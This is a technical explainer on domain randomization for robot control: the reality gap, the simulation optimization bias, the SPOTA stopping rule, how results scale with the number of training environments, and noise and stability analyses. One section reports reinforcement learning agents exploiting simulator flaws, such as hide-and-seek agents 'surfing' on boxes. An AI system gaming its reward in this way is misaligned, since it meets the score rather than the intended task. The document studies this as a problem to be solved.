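# Domain randomization as a defence against overfitting and as a test of black-box components in autonomous systems

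## Learned controllers, simulators and random variation

Domain randomization is a technique for training the control software of robots, drones and other autonomous machines in simulation. Engineers use thousands of simulated worlds and randomly vary the settings in each, such as the weight of a robot's leg or the slipperiness of the floor. No simulator copies the real world exactly, but software that works across all these variations is more likely to work there. Random variation also has an older use in engineering, which is to test finished software by measuring how often it fails.

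### From simulation to a walking robot

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a controller that lets a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, follow joystick commands. A *controller*, usually called a *policy* in machine learning, is a rule that turns observations into actions. Here, an observation is a list of 45 numbers, including the angle and speed of every joint, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the joystick command. An action is a list of 12 target angles, one per joint, which a simple feedback loop converts into motor torques. The rule is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights.

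The robot learns its gait by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. At each time step the simulator computes a *reward*, a number that rises when the robot moves at the commanded velocity and drops for slips, falls and large torques. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, or episode, which ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls. A training algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher returns more likely, keeping each adjustment small so that training stays stable. Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots side by side for 250 million steps in total, or about 30,000 steps per robot. This took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, including three minutes to compile the code.

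Deployment means copying the trained network onto the machine without changing its weights. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of deployment on a two-legged robot. The team exported the network to a standard file, loaded it on the onboard computer and ran it 50 times a second on readings from the joints and a motion sensor. In simulation, the network also received the speed of the robot's body. The real robot cannot measure this directly, so the team filled that input with zeros and relied on the recent history of the other readings to compensate.

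A *domain* is one complete choice of a simulator's settings. The quantities that define it, such as mass, friction, delay or lighting, are the *domain parameters*, written together as ξ. Naik and colleagues trained two walking controllers, drawing new masses, lengths and centres of mass for every episode, uniformly around the default values. For one controller they also drew the friction between foot and floor, from 0.6 to 1.0; for the other they fixed it at 1.0. The two walked about equally well on real carpet. On a wet vinyl sheet, used as a stand-in for ice, the fixed-friction controller fell in 3 of 10 trials and the varied-friction controller in none of 10, though both slipped when walking backward. This is weak evidence, because if the two were equally likely to fall, three falls in twenty trials would still all belong to the fixed-friction controller about one time in ten.

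A *disturbance* is an influence that acts during a run, such as a push, a gust, a late signal or a noisy reading. Other variation changes the world in which the run takes place. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used both. They pushed their simulated humanoids every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version, within episodes of at most 20 seconds, and they also varied mass and friction. Most training recipes of this kind mix the two sorts of variation, and "domain randomization" usually refers to both.

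### The reality gap

The term *reality gap* commonly refers both to the mismatch between simulator and world and to the loss of performance that the mismatch causes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "reality gap" only for the difference between the environments, and defines the "performance gap" as the absolute difference between a controller's expected returns in simulation and in reality. A crude simulator can produce a controller that works on the real machine, provided the controller does not depend on the crude parts. A small performance gap does not prove that a controller is good, since a robot that falls over in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero.

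Simulators differ from real robots in many ways. They usually ignore the bending of limbs under load and the lag in motors. Few model the battery, so a real robot gets less torque than it did in training when its voltage drops during a fast movement. Simulated sensor noise often follows a normal distribution with fixed variance, while real noise changes with temperature, motion and lighting.

The consequences can be hard to foresee. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on humanoid walking, the trained controller held the ankles very stiff. This did no harm in simulation, but it made the real robot, a Unitree G1, stumble frequently when a foot met the ground at an unexpected angle. The team then added random roughness to the simulated terrain, but only from the midpoint of the first training phase, so that the controller could first learn the intended style of movement on flat ground. Seo and colleagues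 describe it as normal to train, deploy, discover a mismatch, correct the simulation and train again, which is also why they care so much about reducing a training run to 15 minutes.

### What training maximizes

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, set out the mathematics. For a single domain, training looks for the weights that maximize

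J(θ, ξ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In words, J of theta and xi is the expected sum, over all time steps t, of gamma to the power t times the reward at step t.

- θ (theta) is the controller's weights, the only thing that training can change.
- ξ (xi) is the domain parameters, which stay put for the moment.
- sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, aₜ the action the controller takes there, and r the reward for that pair.
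- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Seo and colleagues found 0.97 helpful for walking, and at that value a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about a twentieth of an immediate one.
- Σₜ adds up the steps of one run, and E, the expected value, averages over runs, because starting positions and chance events differ even within one domain.

Domain randomization puts a second average around the first:

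J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

J(θ) is the expected value of J(θ, ξ) when ξ is drawn from the distribution p(ξ). This distribution is the rule for drawing domains, for instance "friction anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0, all values equally likely". In most work, an engineer picks it by hand.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of averaging over domains. Suppose controller A gets a return of 100 on a grippy floor and 20 on a slippery one, while controller B gets 85 on both. Training on the grippy floor alone favours A. If p(ξ) gives the two floors equal weight, A averages 60 and training favours B. But if the slippery floor comes up only one time in twenty, A averages 96 and is favoured again, even though training included the slippery floor and A performs poorly on it. A controller can have a high average return despite poor results in rare domains, so choosing p(ξ) means deciding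 how much each condition matters.

Training cannot cover every possible domain, so it averages over a finite sample of them. The best score found on that sample tends to overestimate the controller's performance across all domains, an error called the simulation optimization bias.

### Changing the controller and measuring it

Training on random domains changes the controller, because the algorithm adjusts the weights θ in response to the returns from each batch. Testing keeps θ fixed, so it does not improve the controller. An engineer draws conditions at random from a stated distribution, runs the finished controller in each and counts the failures. If the Go2 controller fell on 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn floors, its estimated *failure probability* would be 2 per cent for that distribution of floors.

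This kind of test needs no access to the internals of the *system under test*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a *black box* if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Most learned controllers are too complex in this sense. Even when every weight of a large neural network is known, there is no practical way to prove from them what the network will do, although such proofs exist for small networks. Testers therefore have to run it. In the survey's formal model, the system and its environment are fixed, and the tester can vary only the disturbances. A simulation run is a function from a sequence of disturbances to a sequence of states. A failure is any run whose states violate a written requirement, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet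 horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

Testers can use that function to estimate a failure probability, by drawing disturbances in proportion to how likely they are, or to search for any disturbance that breaks the requirement. The search, called *falsification*, may find a failure much sooner but does not show how often such a failure would occur.

Training and testing are easy to confuse because both can use the same simulator and even the same p(ξ). The *HuMBLE* stumbles first appeared in testing. After the team added rough terrain to the training, the controller's success on similar terrain was partly due to having trained on it, so a new test would need conditions it had not trained on.

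### Where the idea came from

Randomized simulation was used to test controllers before it was used to train them. Muratore and colleagues trace it back to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which estimates a quantity by repeated random sampling. In the 1980s, control engineers mostly relied on guaranteed margins, which were often far too cautious and had little to do with how the parts of a real machine vary. Stengel and Ryan (1991), in *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems*, proposed estimating the *probability of instability* instead. Their procedure holds the controller fixed, draws the machine's uncertain parameters at random and computes the eigenvalues of the combined system, which determine whether a small deviation dies away or grows. The system is unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part, and the share of unstable draws is the estimated probability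 of instability. Engineers first applied this measure to the flight control of the Space Shuttle.

A worked example in the earlier conference version, *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, shows how much the estimated probability of instability depends on the chosen distribution. The only uncertain parameter was how strongly the control signal acts on the machine. A certain high-gain controller was unstable in 33 per cent of draws from a bell-shaped distribution, but in only 1 per cent of draws from a uniform distribution that cut off the tails. Marrison and Stengel later used such estimates to design controllers in *Stochastic robustness synthesis applied to a benchmark control problem*. A simple search chose the controller's settings to keep the probabilities of instability, overdriven actuators and slow settling low, so the random draws were effectively being used for training.

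*Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) tested how noise in a simulator affects whether a controller trained there works on a real robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural-network controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, by repeatedly scoring many controllers in simulation, then keeping and mutating the better ones. They gave the simulated sensors and motors no noise, the level of noise they had measured on the real robot, or double that level. They then ran the controllers on the robot and judged by eye, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For steering toward a lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Each average covers five controllers and the scoring was subjective, but two of the failures show how controllers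 can come to rely on features of the simulation that the real robot lacks. One noise-free controller circled its simulated arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which no real robot can do. One double-noise controller needed the extra noise to push its light sensors over a threshold, and on the real robot it jittered in front of the lamp.

Controllers could therefore come to rely on the noise itself. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) presents a method designed to avoid this. The designer first identifies and models the interactions between robot and world that the task needs, called the "base set". Everything else in the simulator is an "implementation aspect", with no basis in reality. The designer then varies the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that no controller can score reliably while depending on them.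 Finally, the designer varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong, so that successful controllers tolerate the error. In both cases the variation must occur between trials, because evolution can exploit noise that is present at the same level in every trial, like any other dependable feature of the simulated world.

The hypothesis is that controllers that score reliably in a simulator built this way will work in reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. In Jakobi's first trial, a Khepera robot had to drive up a corridor, pass a light on one side and turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and modelled only the walls of an endless corridor, with random sensor responses where the junction should have been. The evolved controllers performed the task robustly on the real robot, though their movements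 were not required to match those in simulation.

The hypothesis offers a weaker guarantee than it seems to. A controller that uses only what the simulator models, and tolerates the errors in the model, will transfer almost by definition, but it is an open question whether the variation forces controllers to meet these conditions. Jakobi admits that implementation aspects can be subtle and hard to spot, so a designer may fail to vary some of them. But if there is too much variation, no successful controller evolves.

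Researchers revived the idea with deep neural networks, starting with images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid collisions using only rendered images of invented hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, then flew it down real corridors. It sometimes hit things but did better than the methods they compared it with. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, stated the modern form of the hypothesis, which is that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation". Their network was an object detector, not a controller. Trained on deliberately unrealistic textures, it located real blocks on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images, so some overfitting to the simulator remained.

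In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the simulated physics, which random images and sensor noise leave unchanged, for a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of every link in the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. They drew most of these once per episode and then held them fixed, much as Jakobi had advised, but drew the sensor noise and the time between actions anew at every step.

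## How a controller overfits its simulator

A controller has overfitted its simulator when part of its score there depends on features that other domains, including the real one, do not share. The simulated physics may contain errors that can raise the score, and training tends to produce controllers that exploit them. Overfitting can also occur when the physics is sound but there are too few training domains, so the controller suits those domains but not the range they came from. Adding domains from the same simulator helps when there are too few, but it does not remove an error that every domain contains.

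### Exploiting errors in the physics

Reinforcement learning raises the return by whatever means the simulator allows. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) documents a clear case in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a walled area in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. They could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Hiders earned 1 when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building. The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge.

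After 380 million episodes, the seekers began to "surf". A seeker used a locked ramp to get on top of a box, grabbed the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box moved with the player holding it. The fault was in the movement rule that the researchers had written, but they also saw players exploit inaccuracies in the physics simulation itself. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, commented that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Random variation did not prevent the surfing because it changed the rooms, walls and number of boxes from episode to episode, but not the movement rule.

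*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish whose simulator used an approximation of the water that needed little compute and was fitted to moderate swimming movements. A controller trained to command the motor directly settled on a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The return did not reveal that the controller had left the range where the model was reliable. In the paper's words, "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The team never ran this controller on the fish, so its real swimming performance is unknown. They instead let the controller adjust only a handful of gait parameters, so that the physics had to be right only for the motions those parameters could produce.

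Making the simulator more accurate on average may not solve the problem. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's next state and can replace a physics engine during training. Controllers trained inside one published network could walk when Singh moved them to a conventional physics simulator. Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of that network on new physics data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed. One likely reason is that Singh measured prediction error on recorded motion, whereas training pushes the robot toward whatever states earn the most reward, including states missing from the recordings. For example, the 200 seconds of walking published with the original network include no falls. The study covers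 one robot and one gait, and it did not use hardware.

### The simulation optimization bias

Training on a finite sample of domains would make a controller look better than it is, even if the physics were perfect in every domain. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) brought the mathematics of this effect into robotics in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. The mathematics came from optimization under uncertainty, where it dates to the late 1980s and 1990s.

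As before, J(θ) is the expected return of a controller with weights θ over the whole distribution of domains. Training has only n sampled domains, ξ₁ to ξₙ, and maximizes the average return over those:

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ)

For a controller chosen in advance, this sample average is a fair estimate, since its expected value is J(θ). But training chooses the controller that does best on these particular n domains, and part of its lead over other controllers is luck. The *simulation optimization bias* is the average size of the resulting overestimate:

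b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ)

Both maxima run over all possible weights, and the expected value runs over all the samples of n domains that could have come up.

The proof that b is never negative is short. Let θ* be the controller with the best true score. On any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of θ*, because θ* was one of the controllers available:

max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*)

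Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the left side into the first term of b and the right side into J(θ*), the second term. So the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectation. The bias is zero only if θ* ranks first or ties for first on practically every sample.

Overfitting also affects the controller itself, because the winner on the sample is usually not θ*. Its true score falls short of the best possible one by its *optimality gap*:

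G(θ) = J(θ*) − J(θ)

The drop in score from the training sample to the whole distribution is therefore, on average, the bias plus the optimality gap.

### A worked example

Suppose the controller is a single number θ, such as a motor setting, and ξ is the best setting for a given domain. The score is −(θ − ξ)², so a perfect match scores 0. Let ξ vary between domains with a variance of 1. No single setting suits every domain, so even the best fixed θ, the mean of ξ, has a true score (its average over all domains) of −1.

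The true mean is unknown during training, and setting θ to the average of the n sampled domains minimises the error on them. The sampled values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the mean squared error on the sample is 1 − 1/n, compared with 1 around the true mean. On new domains, the mean squared error is 1 + 1/n, where 1 comes from the spread of the domains and 1/n from the error in the estimated mean.

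| Domains in training (n) | Average apparent score, −(1 − 1/n) | Average true score, −(1 + 1/n) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | −0.99 | −1.01 | 0.02 |

With one domain, the controller appears perfect, but its expected error is twice the best achievable. With 100 domains, its apparent and expected errors are both within 0.01 of the best achievable. In this example the bias and the average optimality gap both equal 1/n, but in general they differ.

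### Why the bias shrinks as domains are added

Muratore and colleagues prove that, for any score, adding a domain cannot increase the bias. The argument is easiest to see with three domains, A, B and C. A controller's average score over all three is the same as the average of its scores on the pairs AB, AC and BC. Suppose an engineer could now tune a separate controller for each pair. Each pair's score would be at least as high as before, since the engineer could always keep the original controller. So the best score on three domains is no higher than the average of the best scores on the three pairs. Each pair is itself a random sample of two domains, so the expected best score cannot rise when the sample grows from two to three. The same reasoning applies to any n:

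E[ max Ĵₙ₊₁(θ) ] ≤ E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ]

The true optimum, max J(θ), does not depend on n, so the bias shrinks or stays the same. This holds only on average, because in a particular run the extra domain may be an easy one that raises the best score. The proof also assumes that training finds the best weights for every sample, which reinforcement learning cannot guarantee.

### SPOTA: a stopping rule based on the gap

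An engineer who wants to know when there are enough domains would like to compute the optimality gap of the current controller, but this requires the unknown J(θ*). Muratore and colleagues estimate it by comparing the controller with rivals trained on fresh domains. For a candidate controller θc, the estimate is

Ĝₙ(θc) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θc)

on n domains that the candidate has not trained on. The rival has the advantage of having trained on them, so the estimate is too high on average, and the excess is exactly the simulation optimization bias. This makes it a cautious estimate. In the quadratic example, with ten domains for the candidate and ten new ones for the rival, the true gap averages 0.1 and the estimate averages 0.2.

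Their algorithm, Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), uses the estimate as follows:

1. Draw a set of random domains, five in the first round, and train a candidate controller on them with PPO.
2. Draw a new set of domains and train a reference controller on it, starting from the candidate's weights. Do this 20 times, with new domains each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference controller in that reference's domains, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
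4. If a difference is negative, training has failed to find a reference better than the candidate. Try the other reference controllers in that domain, and if none beats the candidate, set the difference to zero.
5. Resample the differences 1,000 times to obtain a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their mean. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of domains and start again with a new candidate.

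Each round takes 21 training runs, and only one of them produces a controller that might be deployed. Muratore and colleagues accept that training a single controller on all the simulated data would probably make it more robust, but this would leave no estimate of the gap.

They tried the method on two laboratory machines: a ball balancer, in which two motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and a cart-pole, in which a cart moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. They randomized quantities such as mass, friction, motor strength and the delay before an action takes effect. Each step earns at most 1, and a training episode lasts up to 2,000 or 2,500 steps. The final bounds were 46.42 for the ball balancer and 55.14 for the cart-pole, below the thresholds of 50 and 60.

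Muratore and colleagues tested each controller on the real ball balancer in 40 four-second runs, five from each of eight starting positions, and on the real cart-pole in ten eight-second runs. Controllers trained by ordinary PPO on the manufacturer's nominal values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two runs on the ball balancer and in every run on the cart-pole. Controllers trained on random domains transferred in most cases, though all of them lost more performance on the cart-pole. The researchers attributed this to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

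These results support training on many domains, but they provide little evidence about the stopping rule, because some of the randomized controllers were trained by EPOpt, an earlier method that concentrates on the domains where the controller does worst and has no such rule. The rule's guarantee also has weaknesses. If training produces poor reference controllers, the candidate looks closer to the optimum than it is. The bound applies to the average over domains, so the loss in any one domain can exceed it. Repeating the check every round gives an inadequate candidate several chances to pass by luck, so the real confidence is below 95 per cent. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the real machine is one of the domains that p(ξ) could produce, so the estimated gap doesn't account for anything the simulator leaves out, such as the worn gear.

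### How many training environments are enough

The theory predicts that the gap between training and unseen domains should close as training domains multiply, but not how many domains a given task needs. Researchers began to measure this systematically around 2018. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained controllers on between 1 and 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulator's random choices, and tested them on 100 others. In a task called Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. The average test score (higher is better) was −101.09 after training on one seed, −74.59 on two, −52.77 on five and −49.68 on 100, so five box positions were almost enough. But when the researchers put five boxes in the scene and rewarded only one of them, a gap remained even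 with 100 seeds. In another task, which involved uncovering a picture bit by bit and naming what it showed, a gap remained after training on 10,000 pictures.

They also tested directly whether controllers memorize their training seeds. In a simulated cart-pole task, they multiplied the reward by random factors between −1 and 1 in parts of the state space, using different factors for each seed. Controllers trained on one seed learned the scrambled reward. Those trained on 100 seeds could not memorize so many versions and learned the true reward, unless the scrambling covered the entire state space.

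In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger experiment with CoinRun, a video game they designed for the purpose. The player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, and each level is generated from a random seed. They trained eight controllers on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in total. Each controller trained for 256 million steps, and the team repeated the experiment five times with new sets. With 100 levels, the controllers solved 99.45 per cent of the training levels but only 66.79 per cent of unseen ones. With 4,000 levels the figures were 90.18 and 78.35 per cent, and with 16,000 they were 89.24 and 87.58 per cent, so the gap shrank from 33 percentage points to less than 2.

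The number of levels needed also depended on the network and the task. A deeper network trained on 4,000 levels scored 95.87 per cent on unseen ones, within two points of its training score. In randomly generated mazes, however, the same type of network with added memory still had a gap of more than 5 points between training and unseen mazes after training on 32,000. In a harder version of CoinRun, the training score fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, as the theory predicts, but then rose to 15.96 with unlimited levels. The best possible score on the training set cannot rise on average as the set grows, so the controllers trained on small sets must have been well short of the best possible score. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more levels of intermediate difficulty from which to learn general skills.

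*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement on a robot task. The researchers took a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and trained it further by reinforcement learning to pick up one object and place it on another. Software generated the simulated scenes from text descriptions, with different objects and backgrounds. Each row in the table averages three runs on different sets of scenes, and the unseen scenes came from the same generator.

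| Training scenes | Success on training scenes (%) | Success on unseen scenes (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 53.2 | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7 | 61.3 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 72.4 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 2.6 |

Every run had the same computing budget, so the model got less practice in each scene as the number of scenes grew. Between 25 and 50 scenes, success on unseen scenes rose by only 0.3 points, and the gap between training and unseen scenes narrowed almost entirely because results on the training scenes got worse. The gap was much wider on scenes built with objects from a different generator, where the model trained on 50 scenes succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time, 17.2 points below its training score. The simulation optimization bias covers only new draws from the same distribution, so a bias of zero would not rule out such a loss.

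Choi and colleagues also ran 240 trials on a real arm. A model trained on 100 scenes succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for the model they had started from. This shows that the training as a whole improved performance on the real arm, but not how much the number of scenes contributed, because they did not test a model trained on fewer scenes there.

Two other recent experiments suggest that the benefit of more environments depends on how much there is to vary. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a set of simulated kitchens for household robots, success in ten new kitchens rose from 29.6 to 39.6 per cent when the number of training kitchens increased from 5 to 25. Increasing it to 2,500 added only 5.1 points. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the robot itself, training one controller on demonstrations from about 800,000 computer-generated arms with different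 joints, lengths and masses. The controller succeeded in 63.0 per cent of trials with arms and scenes it had not trained on. Training on half of the arms lowered this by 6.5 points, and training on an eighth, about 100,000 arms, lowered it by 26.8, so success was still improving well beyond 100,000 arms.

Removing arms also removed their demonstrations, so some of that loss may come from having less data. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) studied the effects of the number of robots and the amount of data separately for walking robots. Training on more robots improved performance on unseen ones, while collecting more data from a fixed set of robots brought diminishing returns.

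## Why random variation reduces overfitting

As the number of training domains grows, the performance gap between training and unseen domains closes. We cannot tell from the gap alone what changed in the controller, but there are three theoretical explanations. Adding small noise to the inputs makes a controller less sensitive to their exact values. Averaging over domains penalizes controllers that become unstable in some of them. A controller with memory can also infer its domain from recent observations and adapt.

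### Noise on the inputs

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that when a network learns from inputs paired with target outputs, adding a little random noise to the inputs has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training error for steep slopes in the function the network learns. Penalties on the size of a function's derivatives, known as Tikhonov regularization, stop a flexible function from bending to fit every data point.

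Take a network with one input x, output y(x) and target t, and measure its error as ½(y(x) − t)². During training, add to x a random number ε with mean zero and variance η². If ε is small, a Taylor expansion gives

y(x + ε) ≈ y(x) + ε y′(x) + ½ ε² y″(x)

where y′ is the slope of the function and y″ its curvature. Now put this into the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ε average to zero, and ε² averages to η², which leaves

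average error ≈ ½(y − t)² + ½ η² (y′)² + ½ η² (y − t) y″

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is a penalty on the slope. The third is a problem because it can be negative, and Bishop's main contribution was to show that it can be ignored. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each input is the average of its targets, and the noise shifts this optimum only by order η². The average of y − t is therefore of order η², which makes the third term of order η⁴, negligible beside the second. Individual targets can still lie far from y, because only their average has to be close. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) derive the same penalty by assuming that the network fits every training point, which makes y − t zero.

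A linear example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the right output equals the input, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the network is y = wx. If noise with standard deviation η is added to the inputs, the average error is ½(w − 1)² + ½η²w², which is smallest at w = 1/(1 + η²). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers w from 1 to 0.99. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as that of the inputs, lowers it to 0.5, so the network responds half as strongly as it should.

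The expansion is exact for a straight line at any noise level, but for other functions it fails once the noise is large enough to reach inputs where the slope is different. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022) notes that the expansion needs corrections when noise carries a ReLU's input across zero, where the slope changes. At an input of −0.5, for example, a ReLU has zero slope, so the formula predicts no penalty, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes the input above zero 31 per cent of the time and changes the output. Noise still regularizes in such cases, but not through the slope alone. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves that, for large two-layer networks in which training adjusts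 only the output weights, training with noise is equivalent to training without noise but with a different activation function and an extra penalty on the weights.

Random noise can also create inputs that never occur. Real data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and noise in many dimensions moves a data point almost straight off that surface. For example, if a simulator adds independent noise to every joint angle of a robot standing on the floor, the readings may put one foot below the ground. Jacobsen and colleagues tried noise that follows the surface. In their tests on curved surfaces in three dimensions, it improved generalization where the curvature was strong. Moving off the surface is less of a problem for a sensor whose real errors are also independent.

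Bishop's proof assumes a fixed set of examples. A controller's actions change what it observes next, so noise at one step affects the rest of the run, and the equivalence no longer holds exactly. The same expansion can, however, describe small variation in a domain parameter. If ξ varies around its nominal value ξ₀ with variance σ², the average return is approximately

J(θ, ξ₀) + ½ σ² J″(θ, ξ₀)

where J″ is the curvature of the return as ξ changes. A controller that exploits one exact value of friction has a return with a sharp peak there, so J″ is strongly negative and the average drops. Training then favours controllers whose return is nearly flat around the nominal value. This approximation also needs small variation, and it fails badly where a slight change in the domain makes the machine unstable.

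### Averaging and instability

Let x be the distance of a machine from where it should be, and let the machine respond to an action u according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

The domain parameter b is the strength with which actions move the machine. The controller is u = −k·x, so training has to choose only the gain k. The cost, which should be low, is the sum of x² over all steps. Substituting the controller into the first equation gives

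x(t+1) = (1 − bk)·x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. Starting from x = 1, the cost is a geometric series:

C = 1 + (1 − bk)² + (1 − bk)⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − (1 − bk)²)

The sum is finite only if bk lies between 0 and 2. Above 2, every correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, so x grows without limit.

In a simulator with b = 1, the best gain is k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. The table compares this gain with a lower one of 0.75.

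| Strength b | Error multiplier, k = 1 | Cost, k = 1 | Error multiplier, k = 0.75 | Cost, k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.625 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | infinite | −0.575 | 1.49 |

The cautious gain has a cost about 7 per cent higher than k = 1 at b = 1 and 23 per cent higher at b = 0.5, but it keeps the system stable in all three domains. If the three domains are equally likely, its average cost is 1.40, while the average for k = 1 is infinite. The best single gain is about 0.69, with an average cost of 1.37.

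Even if the third domain were rarer, k = 1 would still have an infinite average cost, because any positive chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, note that this holds for linear systems generally, so domain randomization acts much like a requirement to be stable across the whole sampled range. On the slippery floor in the first section, a poor run lost only a limited amount of return, so a floor that seldom came up could have little effect on training.

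Real training falls between these two cases because episodes end. Suppose b is 2.1 in one domain out of 1,000 and 1 in all the others. Over 10 steps, the gain k = 1 has a cost of about 27 in the rare domain, which brings its average to only 1.03, so training selects it over k = 0.75, which averages 1.07. Over 50 steps, its cost in the rare domain is about 65,600, and training no longer selects it. Ending an episode when the robot falls also limits how much an unstable controller can lose, as does discounting later rewards. With the discount of 0.97 that Seo and colleagues used for walking, an error that grows by 1 per cent per step has a finite total cost.

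How often the simulator draws b matters too. If it draws a new b from the three values at every step, the squared error under k = 1 is multiplied by 0.49 per step on average, and the expected cost is only 1.95. Training would not heavily penalize this gain, even though it makes the error diverge on any machine whose b is always 2.1. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction in general terms. It says that variation that is independent at each step gives robustness mainly on average, while variation that lasts for a whole run represents a different machine.

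Averaging protects only against instability in the domains it includes. If an engineer worried about weak motors trains only on b = 0.5 and b = 1, the best gain is about 1.24, because a weak motor needs a stronger command. With this gain, the system diverges once b exceeds about 1.6. Training on the nominal value alone would have given k = 1, which is stable up to b = 2, so randomization has made the controller less robust to strong motors.

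### Finding the best average controller

An infinite cost gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. In the same work on policy gradients, Fujinami and colleagues avoid this problem by discounting future costs heavily at first, then gradually removing the discount. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the cost of k = 1 at b = 2.1 is 31.25, and the algorithm can reduce it by lowering the gain. Once the gain is lower, the algorithm can raise the discount factor without the cost becoming infinite. Fujinami and colleagues proved that gradient descent then reaches the best controller for a fixed sample of linear systems, provided the systems are similar enough.

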